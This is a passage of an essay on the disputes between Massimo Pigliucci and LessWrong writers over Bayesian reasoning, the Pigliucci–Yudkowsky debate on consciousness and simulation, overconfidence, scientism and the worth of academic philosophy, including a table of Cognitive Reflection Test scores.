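Ian Pollock, writing on Pigliucci's blog, answered the worry about effort by recommending a method that needs much less arithmetic. He suggested using the odds form of Bayes' theorem for vague everyday questions, such as whether a driver who has just swerved into the next lane is drunk. If 1 driver in 100 is drunk at that hour, and drunk drivers swerve like that 20 times as often as sober ones, the odds that this driver is drunk are 20:99, a probability of about 17%. If 1 in 300 is drunk and drunk drivers swerve 50 times as often, the probability is about 14%. Late on a Saturday night, when 1 driver in 20 might be drunk, a ratio of 20 makes the probability slightly more than half. The guesses are crude, but they show clearly that the time of night matters a great deal.

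Pollock also tried the method on a jury case in which a boy is accused of stabbing his father, and a knife like one the boy had bought is found at the scene. He put the chance of finding the knife there at 0.6 if the boy was guilty, since a guilty boy might have taken it away. Nobody measured that 0.6, and such figures could supply the "patina of pseudo-rigor" Pigliucci disliked. But replacing it with 0.3 or 0.9 changes the result by a factor of two at most. The chance of finding such a knife if the boy was innocent matters more, because it might be 1 in 10 or 1 in 1,000, and the choice changes the result a hundredfold. A juror who writes the numbers down can at least see which of them to argue about.

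Scott Alexander defended a broader Bayesianism in *On first looking into Chapman's "Pop Bayesianism"*. The blogger David Chapman had complained that people promoted Bayesianism as the solution to everything when it was meaningless or irrelevant as a philosophy. Alexander replied by describing two rivals to it. Those he called Aristotelians think they should either prove a claim or not believe it. Followers of the writer Robert Anton Wilson see that nothing is certain and conclude that they should believe nothing. A Bayesian, in Alexander's sense, holds beliefs with more or less confidence and adjusts them as evidence comes in.

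Chapman doubted that anyone really thinks in black and white, so Alexander gave examples from his own life. As a medical student, he had discussed whether to commit a man who had made possibly suicidal remarks. Another student argued that *any* chance of suicide was enough. Alexander replied that there was also some chance that the other student would shoot himself. The senior psychiatrist took Alexander's side and explained basic probability. Alexander granted that people manage without theory in familiar situations, just as they speak without studying grammar, but he thought they needed theory for politics, religion and philosophy, where instinct is a poor guide.

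In the comments, Chapman said that Bayesianism wasn't wrong but was "extremely limited as an account of effective and accurate thought". He had noticed that whenever he said so, somebody told him that "Bayesianism" just meant being rational and paying attention to evidence. Nobody could disagree with that, and it has very little to do with Bayes. He thought that when people say they believe something "because it is true", they often mean "because scientists say so". He asked how often anyone quantified their uncertainty in daily life, and said that he did so only very occasionally.

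Alexander's hospital story shows that some educated people reason badly about small chances. It supports the idea that belief comes in degrees and that decisions should take account of them. Lippard's objections count against the further claim that Bayes' theorem is a method for forming and changing all beliefs, not against this idea. Neither Pollock's odds nor Alexander's story does much to defend that further claim.

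A commenter called Vaniver offered the most practical reply to Chapman, which was to check stated probabilities against outcomes. Someone who feels 90% certain on many occasions may find that they are right only 70% of the time, and can correct for it. People call this calibration, and it gives "overconfident" a testable meaning.

### Photosynthesis and the 2010 conversation

Pigliucci and Yudkowsky discussed the singularity on Bloggingheads in 2010, but they spent much of the conversation on consciousness. *consciousness is not like photosynthesis* (2013), by a blogger who goes by Disagreeable Me, reprints an edited excerpt of the transcript containing Pigliucci's main argument. Pigliucci said that scientists understand photosynthesis very well and can simulate its chemical reactions in a computer, but that no simulation, however good, will produce sugar. Making sugar requires certain chemicals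 working in a certain way, he argued, so copying the logical structure of the process isn't enough. He thought consciousness was probably similar, a product of living brains that a computer can imitate but not make.

Viewers who wrote about the conversation at the time reported that Yudkowsky defined intelligence by what it does. On this view, a machine that can solve a wide enough range of problems is intelligent, and it makes no sense to say it might only be simulating intelligence. He compared this to arithmetic, where a simulated sum is a sum. He also thought it very likely that a computer simulating a brain would be conscious, which Pigliucci thought very unlikely. Pigliucci discussed intelligence and consciousness together because the only intelligence anyone knows of, in humans and some animals, comes with consciousness.

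The blogger Disagreeable Me sided with Yudkowsky. He argued that the brain's job is to process information, and that information is the same whatever carries it, just as a novel is the same in hardback or as an audiobook. When he put this to Pigliucci, Pigliucci reacted as if the blogger had denied that brains make chemicals. Disagreeable Me meant that an electronic replacement could do the same work without those chemicals.

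Each analogy is circular. If consciousness is a physical product like sugar, the simulation won't contain it, and if it is a kind of computation, the simulation will. Disagreeable Me also argued from evolution. If a brain could do all its information processing without consciousness, there would have been no selective pressure for consciousness, so the processing and the consciousness probably can't be separated. A reader who shared his conclusion still found this argument unsound, because evolution produces plenty of side effects, and consciousness may simply come with the easiest way of building a clever brain out of cells. Disagreeable Me granted that the argument wasn't conclusive.

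Pigliucci also had a broader complaint about the computational view, suggesting in 2013 that LessWrong writers liked algorithms because they hoped to upload minds into computers one day. He called this "crypto-dualism", since it treats the mind as something that can leave its body. The comparison with a novel is a fair answer to that, because a text needs some physical copy but no particular one. He also noted that no program can produce all the truths of number theory and nothing else, which he took to show that algorithms have severe limits even in mathematics. The theorem is correct, but it doesn't show that people have an advantage over machines, because no human has produced all those truths either.

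Pigliucci seems to have left open the decisive question for the singularity, which is whether a computer could *behave* like a human brain. Disagreeable Me thought he was agnostic about it. A commenter named Richard pointed out that such a computer could do what human brains do, including designing better computers, whether or not it was conscious. The singularity could therefore happen even if Pigliucci is right about photosynthesis.

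Events have supported Yudkowsky on AI's capabilities. Pigliucci wrote in 2009 that artificial intelligence had little to show for decades of effort, and he suspected that human intelligence wasn't algorithmic in the way that computer programs are. By late 2026 AI systems could prove theorems that mathematicians had tried and failed to prove, and they often finished programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. Neither ability is evidence about consciousness, since Pigliucci's argument allowed for simulations that work perfectly. Chalmers's prediction of machines that vastly surpass human intelligence also remains unresolved, because success at mathematics and programming doesn't show how far or how fast AI will advance.

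### Distrust and overconfidence

Pigliucci opened his 2010 post with his distrust of singularity enthusiasts, and Pollock objected in the comments. He argued that nobody can learn whether a self-improving AI is feasible by studying the psychology of the people who believe in it. He accepted that busy people need shortcuts, but thought they should feel a twinge of guilt about judging an idea by its supporters. He compared mentioning personalities in a discussion that was meant to be rational to bringing vodka to an Alcoholics Anonymous meeting. He ended by wondering whether he was too strict.

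He was right on the main point, as the likelihood ratio shows. Suppose a group would promote the singularity just as eagerly whether or not it was possible. Its enthusiasm then has a likelihood ratio of one, so a listener should ignore it and go back to the probability they held before. Distrust alone can't justify a lower probability unless the group tends to prefer false ideas to true ones. Pigliucci had other arguments, including the ones he had made against Chalmers, but they have to be judged separately from the deep orange alert.

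Pigliucci raises overconfidence mostly in asides in his two posts on LessWrong. In the 2010 comments, he remarked that if the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics were so obviously better, a few smart physicists would have noticed by now. The blogger Topher Hallquist later made the charge at length, accusing the LessWrong community of "crackpot tendencies" and citing Yudkowsky's views on quantum mechanics, philosophy, diet and cryonics (freezing dead people in the hope of reviving them).

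Scott Alexander (2015), in *Contra Hallquist On Scientific Rationality*, called much of this unfair but began with a large concession: "I happen to find Eliezer overconfident as heck a lot of the time." He had told Yudkowsky so, and wasn't persuaded by the essay Yudkowsky referred him to, which argued that people who keep track of their uncertainty internally needn't worry much about broadcasting it.

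Alexander's defence is strongest on cryonics. Hallquist, who had signed up for it himself, wrote that Yudkowsky was sure it would work. Alexander answered that Yudkowsky had clearly said the opposite, and cited a survey of LessWrong readers in which those who had signed up gave cryonics an average chance of 12%, lower than the estimate from similar readers who hadn't. Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky's former co-blogger, gave it 6% and still urged people to join. He and those who had signed up thought a small chance of a very long life was worth a few dollars a month. Whether or not they were right about that, people who give such low estimates aren't claiming to be sure cryonics will work.

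The defence is weaker on many-worlds. Hallquist had accused Yudkowsky of failing to send readers to other views, but Alexander found that Yudkowsky had warned them that many scientists disagreed and told them to check a textbook or ask a physicist they trusted. Alexander also quoted David Deutsch, an Oxford physicist who is just as scornful of the alternatives. This answers Hallquist's accusation, but warning readers of disagreement did not make Yudkowsky any less certain. He had still called belief in a single world insanity, on a question that divides the experts. Alexander acknowledged that confidence suitable for an Oxford professor might not suit a self-taught amateur, but said that he knew nothing about quantum mechanics and did not pursue the point.

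Yudkowsky's reply about private uncertainty is also hard to reconcile with calibration. If he sounds equally sure of a claim he holds at 70% and one he holds at 99%, readers can't tell which to check first, and nobody can later work out how often he was right at each level of confidence. On cryonics, Hanson gave a number that people can argue with, which the word "insanity" doesn't provide.

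## Academic philosophy and the charge of scientism

Hallquist listed philosophy, Pigliucci's profession, among the subjects on which Yudkowsky was too sure of himself. Pigliucci spent years accusing scientists and atheists of contempt for philosophy, which he attributed to scientism. In *Surprise! Naturalistic metaphysics undermines naive determinism* (August 2012), he defined scientism as "an unwarranted over reliance on science" or the thoughtless application of science where it doesn't belong. He was angry that some philosophers had started using the word as praise. His main writings on scientism are about people outside LessWrong, so whether the charge fits the site depends on what its writers said about philosophy.

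### The "community of reason" and New Atheism

Pigliucci's manifesto for the "community of reason", published earlier that month, listed "bizarre beliefs" he had met among skeptics, atheists and secular humanists. These included the dismissal of philosophy and the idea that science can answer moral questions. He replied that science can inform moral questions, but that moral reasoning is a form of philosophical reasoning. He named about fifteen people as role models, including the philosopher Daniel Dennett and the physicist Sean Carroll, but did not name anyone who held these beliefs.

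He also proposed testing whether a person leans towards scientism by seeing if they vigorously deny that the community does. This is a bad test because someone who has looked for such a leaning and found none will deny it just as vigorously, so the denial has a likelihood ratio of about one.

Grania Spingies, a member of Atheist Ireland, liked much of the post but called the accusation of scientism "nearly always a straw-man". She struggled to think of anyone who insisted that science has all the answers or is the only way to find any. The most extreme view she had seen from a well-known scientist was that only science can test whether something is true, which is already close to what Pigliucci was complaining about. One commenter under her post asserted that science *is* the only way to find answers, but he counted anything that leads to well-supported answers as science, which makes his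 claim true by definition and not very informative.

In *New Atheism and the Scientistic Turn in the Atheism Movement*, Pigliucci (2013) redefined scientism to cover both positions. He used the term for treating science as the final judge of all interesting questions, or for stretching the word "science" to include all human knowledge. His main targets were Richard Dawkins, the physicist Victor Stenger and the writer Sam Harris.

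Pigliucci's most detailed case is against Harris. Harris had promised in a subtitle to show how science can determine human values, but said in an endnote that he drew no hard line between science and other ways of discussing facts. Pigliucci called this a bait and switch. Harris had also argued that moral judgements are a kind of fact and therefore open to scientific study. Pigliucci answered that it is a fact that the angles of a Euclidean triangle add up to 180°, but nobody establishes it by experiment. He added that brain scans might measure the pain that genital mutilation causes a girl, but they give no new reason to think it wrong.

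Atheist writers replied quickly. In *Pigliucci to all New Atheists* (2014), published on Why Evolution Is True, Jerry Coyne complained of Pigliucci's arrogance and compared his demand that atheists learn more philosophy to a demand that they learn more theology. In *Philosophism* (2014), published on Freethought Blogs, PZ Myers granted that scientism exists and gave examples, but said "it's usually not us". Stenger replied in the journal article *A Defense of New Atheism* (2014), and Pigliucci (2014) responded in the same issue.

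A charge of scientism requires some idea of where science stops, a question Pigliucci returned to in *Science Unlimited?*, a 2017 collection he edited with the philosopher Maarten Boudry. According to a review of the book in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, he proposed that "science is what scientists do", meaning a social activity that includes running experiments, writing papers and applying for grants. Boudry argued in the same book that no such boundary matters. He wrote that it would be odd to call a plumber a scientist, but that nothing important about knowledge depends on withholding the title. The reviewer sympathized with Pigliucci's proposal but saw a problem with it, since astrologers and homeopaths can copy the institutions of science quite well.

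### LessWrong's argument with itself

Yudkowsky had once written that he had never heard of a central store of naturalistic philosophy built on cognitive science. In March 2011 Luke Muehlhauser, a LessWrong contributor who also ran a philosophy blog, replied that hundreds of philosophers were doing that kind of work. They were following W. V. Quine, the Harvard philosopher who held that philosophy is continuous with science and that philosophers have no privileged source of insight. Muehlhauser argued that LessWrong's standard positions had been standard among Quine's followers for decades. He also listed more than twenty useful contributions by academic philosophers.

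This answers the suspicion that LessWrong's ideas have no standing in philosophy, but it wouldn't have satisfied Pigliucci. In a footnote to the 2013 paper he described Quine's own position as excessively scientistic, because Quine had made the theory of knowledge a branch of psychology. (He did refer readers to an article that finds Quine less scientistic than that.)

Yudkowsky wasn't satisfied either. He thought people could get along with whatever philosophy they picked up from books on AI. He asked Muehlhauser to name one philosophical question that Quine's followers had dissolved into a cognitive algorithm, and to sketch the algorithm. Dissolving a question means explaining how the mind produces it, so that nothing remains to be answered. For instance, people can argue about whether a tree that falls unheard makes a sound until they notice that some mean vibrations in the air and others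 mean the experience of hearing.

It was a reasonable request to make of people who claimed to do philosophy LessWrong's way, but it is a narrow standard for philosophy as a whole. An account of what makes a government legitimate could be clear and correct without containing an algorithm. Pigliucci's complaint about LessWrong's fondness for the word "algorithm" applies here too.

In a follow-up post, *Philosophy* (Muehlhauser, 2011), however, Muehlhauser called the field "a diseased discipline" and estimated that he could use about 5% of it. Analytic philosophers, the mainstream in English-speaking universities, rely on their intuitions about imagined cases, and he thought they had almost no understanding of how brains produce those intuitions. In his view, even Quine's followers spent too much time reinterpreting dead authors and arguing for things he considered settled, such as that people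 are made of atoms. He advised readers with a hard problem to try cognitive science or AI first.

He was nearly as frank about his own side. He wrote that Yudkowsky's best work was scattered over hundreds of blog posts in a private vocabulary, and he wanted it in standard academic form with proper citations. A professional philosopher in the comments had seen how the lack of this could keep specialists from understanding Yudkowsky. The commenter thought it "perfectly healthy" for LessWrong to ignore most academic philosophy, but wanted philosophers to benefit from LessWrong, and so had sent Yudkowsky's long paper on decision theory to five of the world's leading specialists. Those who answered hadn't grasped its main idea, and the commenter blamed the paper.

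David Chalmers, whose lecture on the singularity Pigliucci had attacked in 2009, took a similarly friendly view. Another commenter quotes Chalmers as saying in an online question session that subcommunities with distinctive assumptions are an important mechanism of philosophical progress.

In late 2012 Muehlhauser gave a more careful reason for wanting to change how philosophers are trained. He argued in *Philosophy Needs to Trust Your Rationality Even Though It Shouldn’t* (Muehlhauser, 2012) that scientists can pile up evidence until even stubborn colleagues give in, while philosophers usually have only weak evidence and so depend much more on good judgement. He wanted philosophers to be able to agree after ten bits of evidence, which multiply the odds by about a thousand, instead of needing a thousand bits. As a sign that they can't, he cited a survey in which 25% of philosophers favoured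 ethics based on duties, 24% on consequences and 18% on virtues.

The survey is weaker evidence than it looks. Physicists are just as divided over quantum mechanics, where experiments haven't decided the matter, and nobody concludes that they are bad at physics. Questions that philosophy helps to answer also tend to leave the field, and the unsolved ones that remain will divide philosophers however well they think. In the interview *Massimo Pigliucci on philosophy clubs and the Community of Reason*, Pigliucci said that parts of physics and psychology had passed from philosophers to scientists once someone found a way to test them. Commenters on LessWrong made the same observation.

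### The reasoning-test scores

Muehlhauser also cited scores on the Cognitive Reflection Test, which has three questions with tempting wrong answers. In the best-known one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people first think that the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. He gave these averages:

| Group | Average score (out of 3) |
|---|---|
| People at a LessWrong meetup | 2.69 |
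| MIT students | 2.18 |
| Financial planners | 1.76 |
| Princeton undergraduates | 1.63 |
| People waiting for fireworks by the Charles River | 1.53 |
| Psychology undergraduates | 1.50 |
| People with graduate-level philosophy training | 1.32 |
| Florida circuit judges | 1.23 |

On these numbers, philosophers score slightly lower than a crowd at a fireworks display. But the philosophers' figure comes from an internet survey of more than 4,000 people, which Livengood, Sytsma and colleagues reported in *Philosophical Temperament* (2010). They reached nearly the opposite conclusion, that philosophers tend to be significantly more reflective than other people with the same amount of education. An early notice of the study, The Immanent Frame's *The philosophical temperament* (2009), put the number of participants with some philosophical training at nearly 1,000.

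A commenter on LessWrong explained how both results could come from the same data. People in the internet survey generally scored low, averaging 0.65 among those with an undergraduate education and 0.82 among those with a graduate or professional one. The philosophers scored 1.32, half a point above the graduate or professional group. Most of the other groups in the table took the test in different studies under different conditions, so their scores aren't a fair standard for an internet sample. The commenter added that "graduate-level training" includes people who took a course or two while earning a degree in another subject.

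Muehlhauser gave no sample sizes for the MIT students or the meetup. People who go to meetups about avoiding mental traps may well have seen the test's trick questions before, which could have raised the meetup's score. MIT students are also unusually good with numbers, and *The Cognitive Reflection Test*, a study of what the test measures, found that numeracy and skill at insight puzzles both have a large effect on scores.

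In *New Talk*, Nick Byrd reported a preregistered replication of the finding by Livengood and his colleagues, in which people with a doctorate in philosophy again tested as more reflective. It remains unknown whether philosophy makes people reflective or attracts people who already are, as Livengood and his colleagues acknowledged.

Muehlhauser cited better evidence in the same post, from experiments in which the order of the cases affected philosophers' moral judgements, just as it affected other people's. Those experiments tested philosophers on something close to their own work, and they support his view that the training leaves ordinary biases in place. He admitted that a course on biases might not help, since people who know about fallacies can use that knowledge to attack views they dislike.

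### Does the charge fit?

Pigliucci accused the New Atheist leaders of anti-intellectualism as well as scientism. He wrote that one mark of anti-intellectualism is a lack of respect for the value and methods of another field. Yudkowsky's remark about learning philosophy from AI books fits that description fairly well. The charge is harder to apply to Muehlhauser. Pigliucci suspected that most of the New Atheists had never read a professional philosophy paper, but Muehlhauser had spent thousands of hours on the literature. He had a low opinion of the field, though he credited atheist philosophers with ending his own fundamentalist Christianity. Pigliucci was less thorough when he judged Yudkowsky's case for many-worlds after an hour and three posts.

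Scott Alexander denied that rationalists scorn expertise, and Yudkowsky's advice to check his physics with a physicist gives that denial some support. But the advice doesn't show much respect for philosophers, since he didn't tell anyone to consult them about philosophy.

The charge of scientism itself fits LessWrong less well. Yudkowsky argued in 2008 that scientific practice was too weak and that Bayesian reasoning should overrule it, which conflicts with treating science as the final judge. Pigliucci, by contrast, insisted in 2010 that experiment must decide. He had softened this view by 2013, when he described Occam's razor as an extra-empirical criterion that scientists routinely use and saw no problem in that. If LessWrong has a fault of this kind, it is too much trust in probability theory, which Pigliucci's definitions don't quite cover.

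Yudkowsky didn't make Harris's mistake about morality either. He thought moral claims were matters of logic, and Pigliucci largely agreed with him in January 2013. Later that year, Pigliucci used the example of a triangle against Harris to argue that some facts can't be established by experiment, a point Yudkowsky could have made too. Yudkowsky and Pigliucci still disagreed about where moral premises come from, but neither expected to get them from brain scans.

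Pigliucci's response to the book that prompted his definition of scientism narrows the gap further. He spent a semester reading *Every Thing Must Go*, by the philosophers James Ladyman and Don Ross, with a colleague and several students. The title of its first chapter, "In defense of scientism", put him off, but by the end he agreed with Ladyman and Ross on most points. They say that nobody should take seriously a hypothesis that current science puts beyond investigation. They also say that a claim in metaphysics, the study of what the world is ultimately like, must help to connect at least two specific scientific hypotheses. Pigliucci found this "sensible enough". Accepting those rules means accepting most of what Muehlhauser admired in Quine.

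Pigliucci didn't concede that everything reduces to physics, and he valued Ladyman and Ross's book mainly for its argument against that. Ladyman and Ross start with how one theory in physics replaces another. When James Clerk Maxwell's theory of light replaced Augustin-Jean Fresnel's, much of the mathematical form survived, but the account of what light is made of did not. They infer that theories get structure right, and they also claim that the world fundamentally contains only structure and no things. Each science describes patterns in that structure at some scale. On this view, a table is a real pattern, just as a proton is, and biology and economics will never become branches of physics.

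Ladyman and Ross, on whom Pigliucci draws, differ from LessWrong on causation. They hold that causes disappear from fundamental physics and belong to higher-level patterns, so only the other sciences need them. In the comments under Muehlhauser's 2012 post, Yudkowsky took the opposite view, placing the real causal structure in physics. He wrote that "there is causality in physics", and that humans build talk of what would have happened otherwise on top of it.

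Pigliucci drew too strong a conclusion from this when he argued that without fundamental causes there is no fundamental determinism. A theory is deterministic if its laws and the state of the world at one time fix the state at every other time, and it can do that without mentioning causes. Schrödinger's equation does this for the wavefunction. Pigliucci made a better argument in his manifesto, where he said that science hasn't settled the question because some interpretations of quantum mechanics are deterministic and others aren't. A believer in many-worlds will reply that science has settled it, which returns the two sides to the dispute of 2010.

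They still disagree most about the worth of philosophy's past. In December 2012 Muehlhauser proposed training philosophers less on Plato and Kant and more on Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who works on causation, and Daniel Kahneman, the psychologist of biases. One objector was a philosopher who was writing a textbook with Justin Sytsma, a co-author of the study behind the test scores. He agreed that students should spend more time on Pearl and Kahneman than on Plato and Kant, and said that his own training had been like that. He guessed that the same was true of 20 to 25% of the teaching at the leading departments, but pointed out that neither he nor Muehlhauser had data.

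He also asked why philosophy should go out of date faster than science. Muehlhauser had picked 1980 as a rough cut-off, but Kahneman's papers from the 1970s are still worth reading, and the philosopher argued that Bertrand Russell and Rudolf Carnap are too. He thought universities needed one department to house the weirdos, since a few of their ideas turn out to be very valuable. Muehlhauser replied that he had only asked for less of the old work. In 2011 he had already given an example that supported the other side, when he noted that Pearl's work on causation built on earlier accounts by philosophers.
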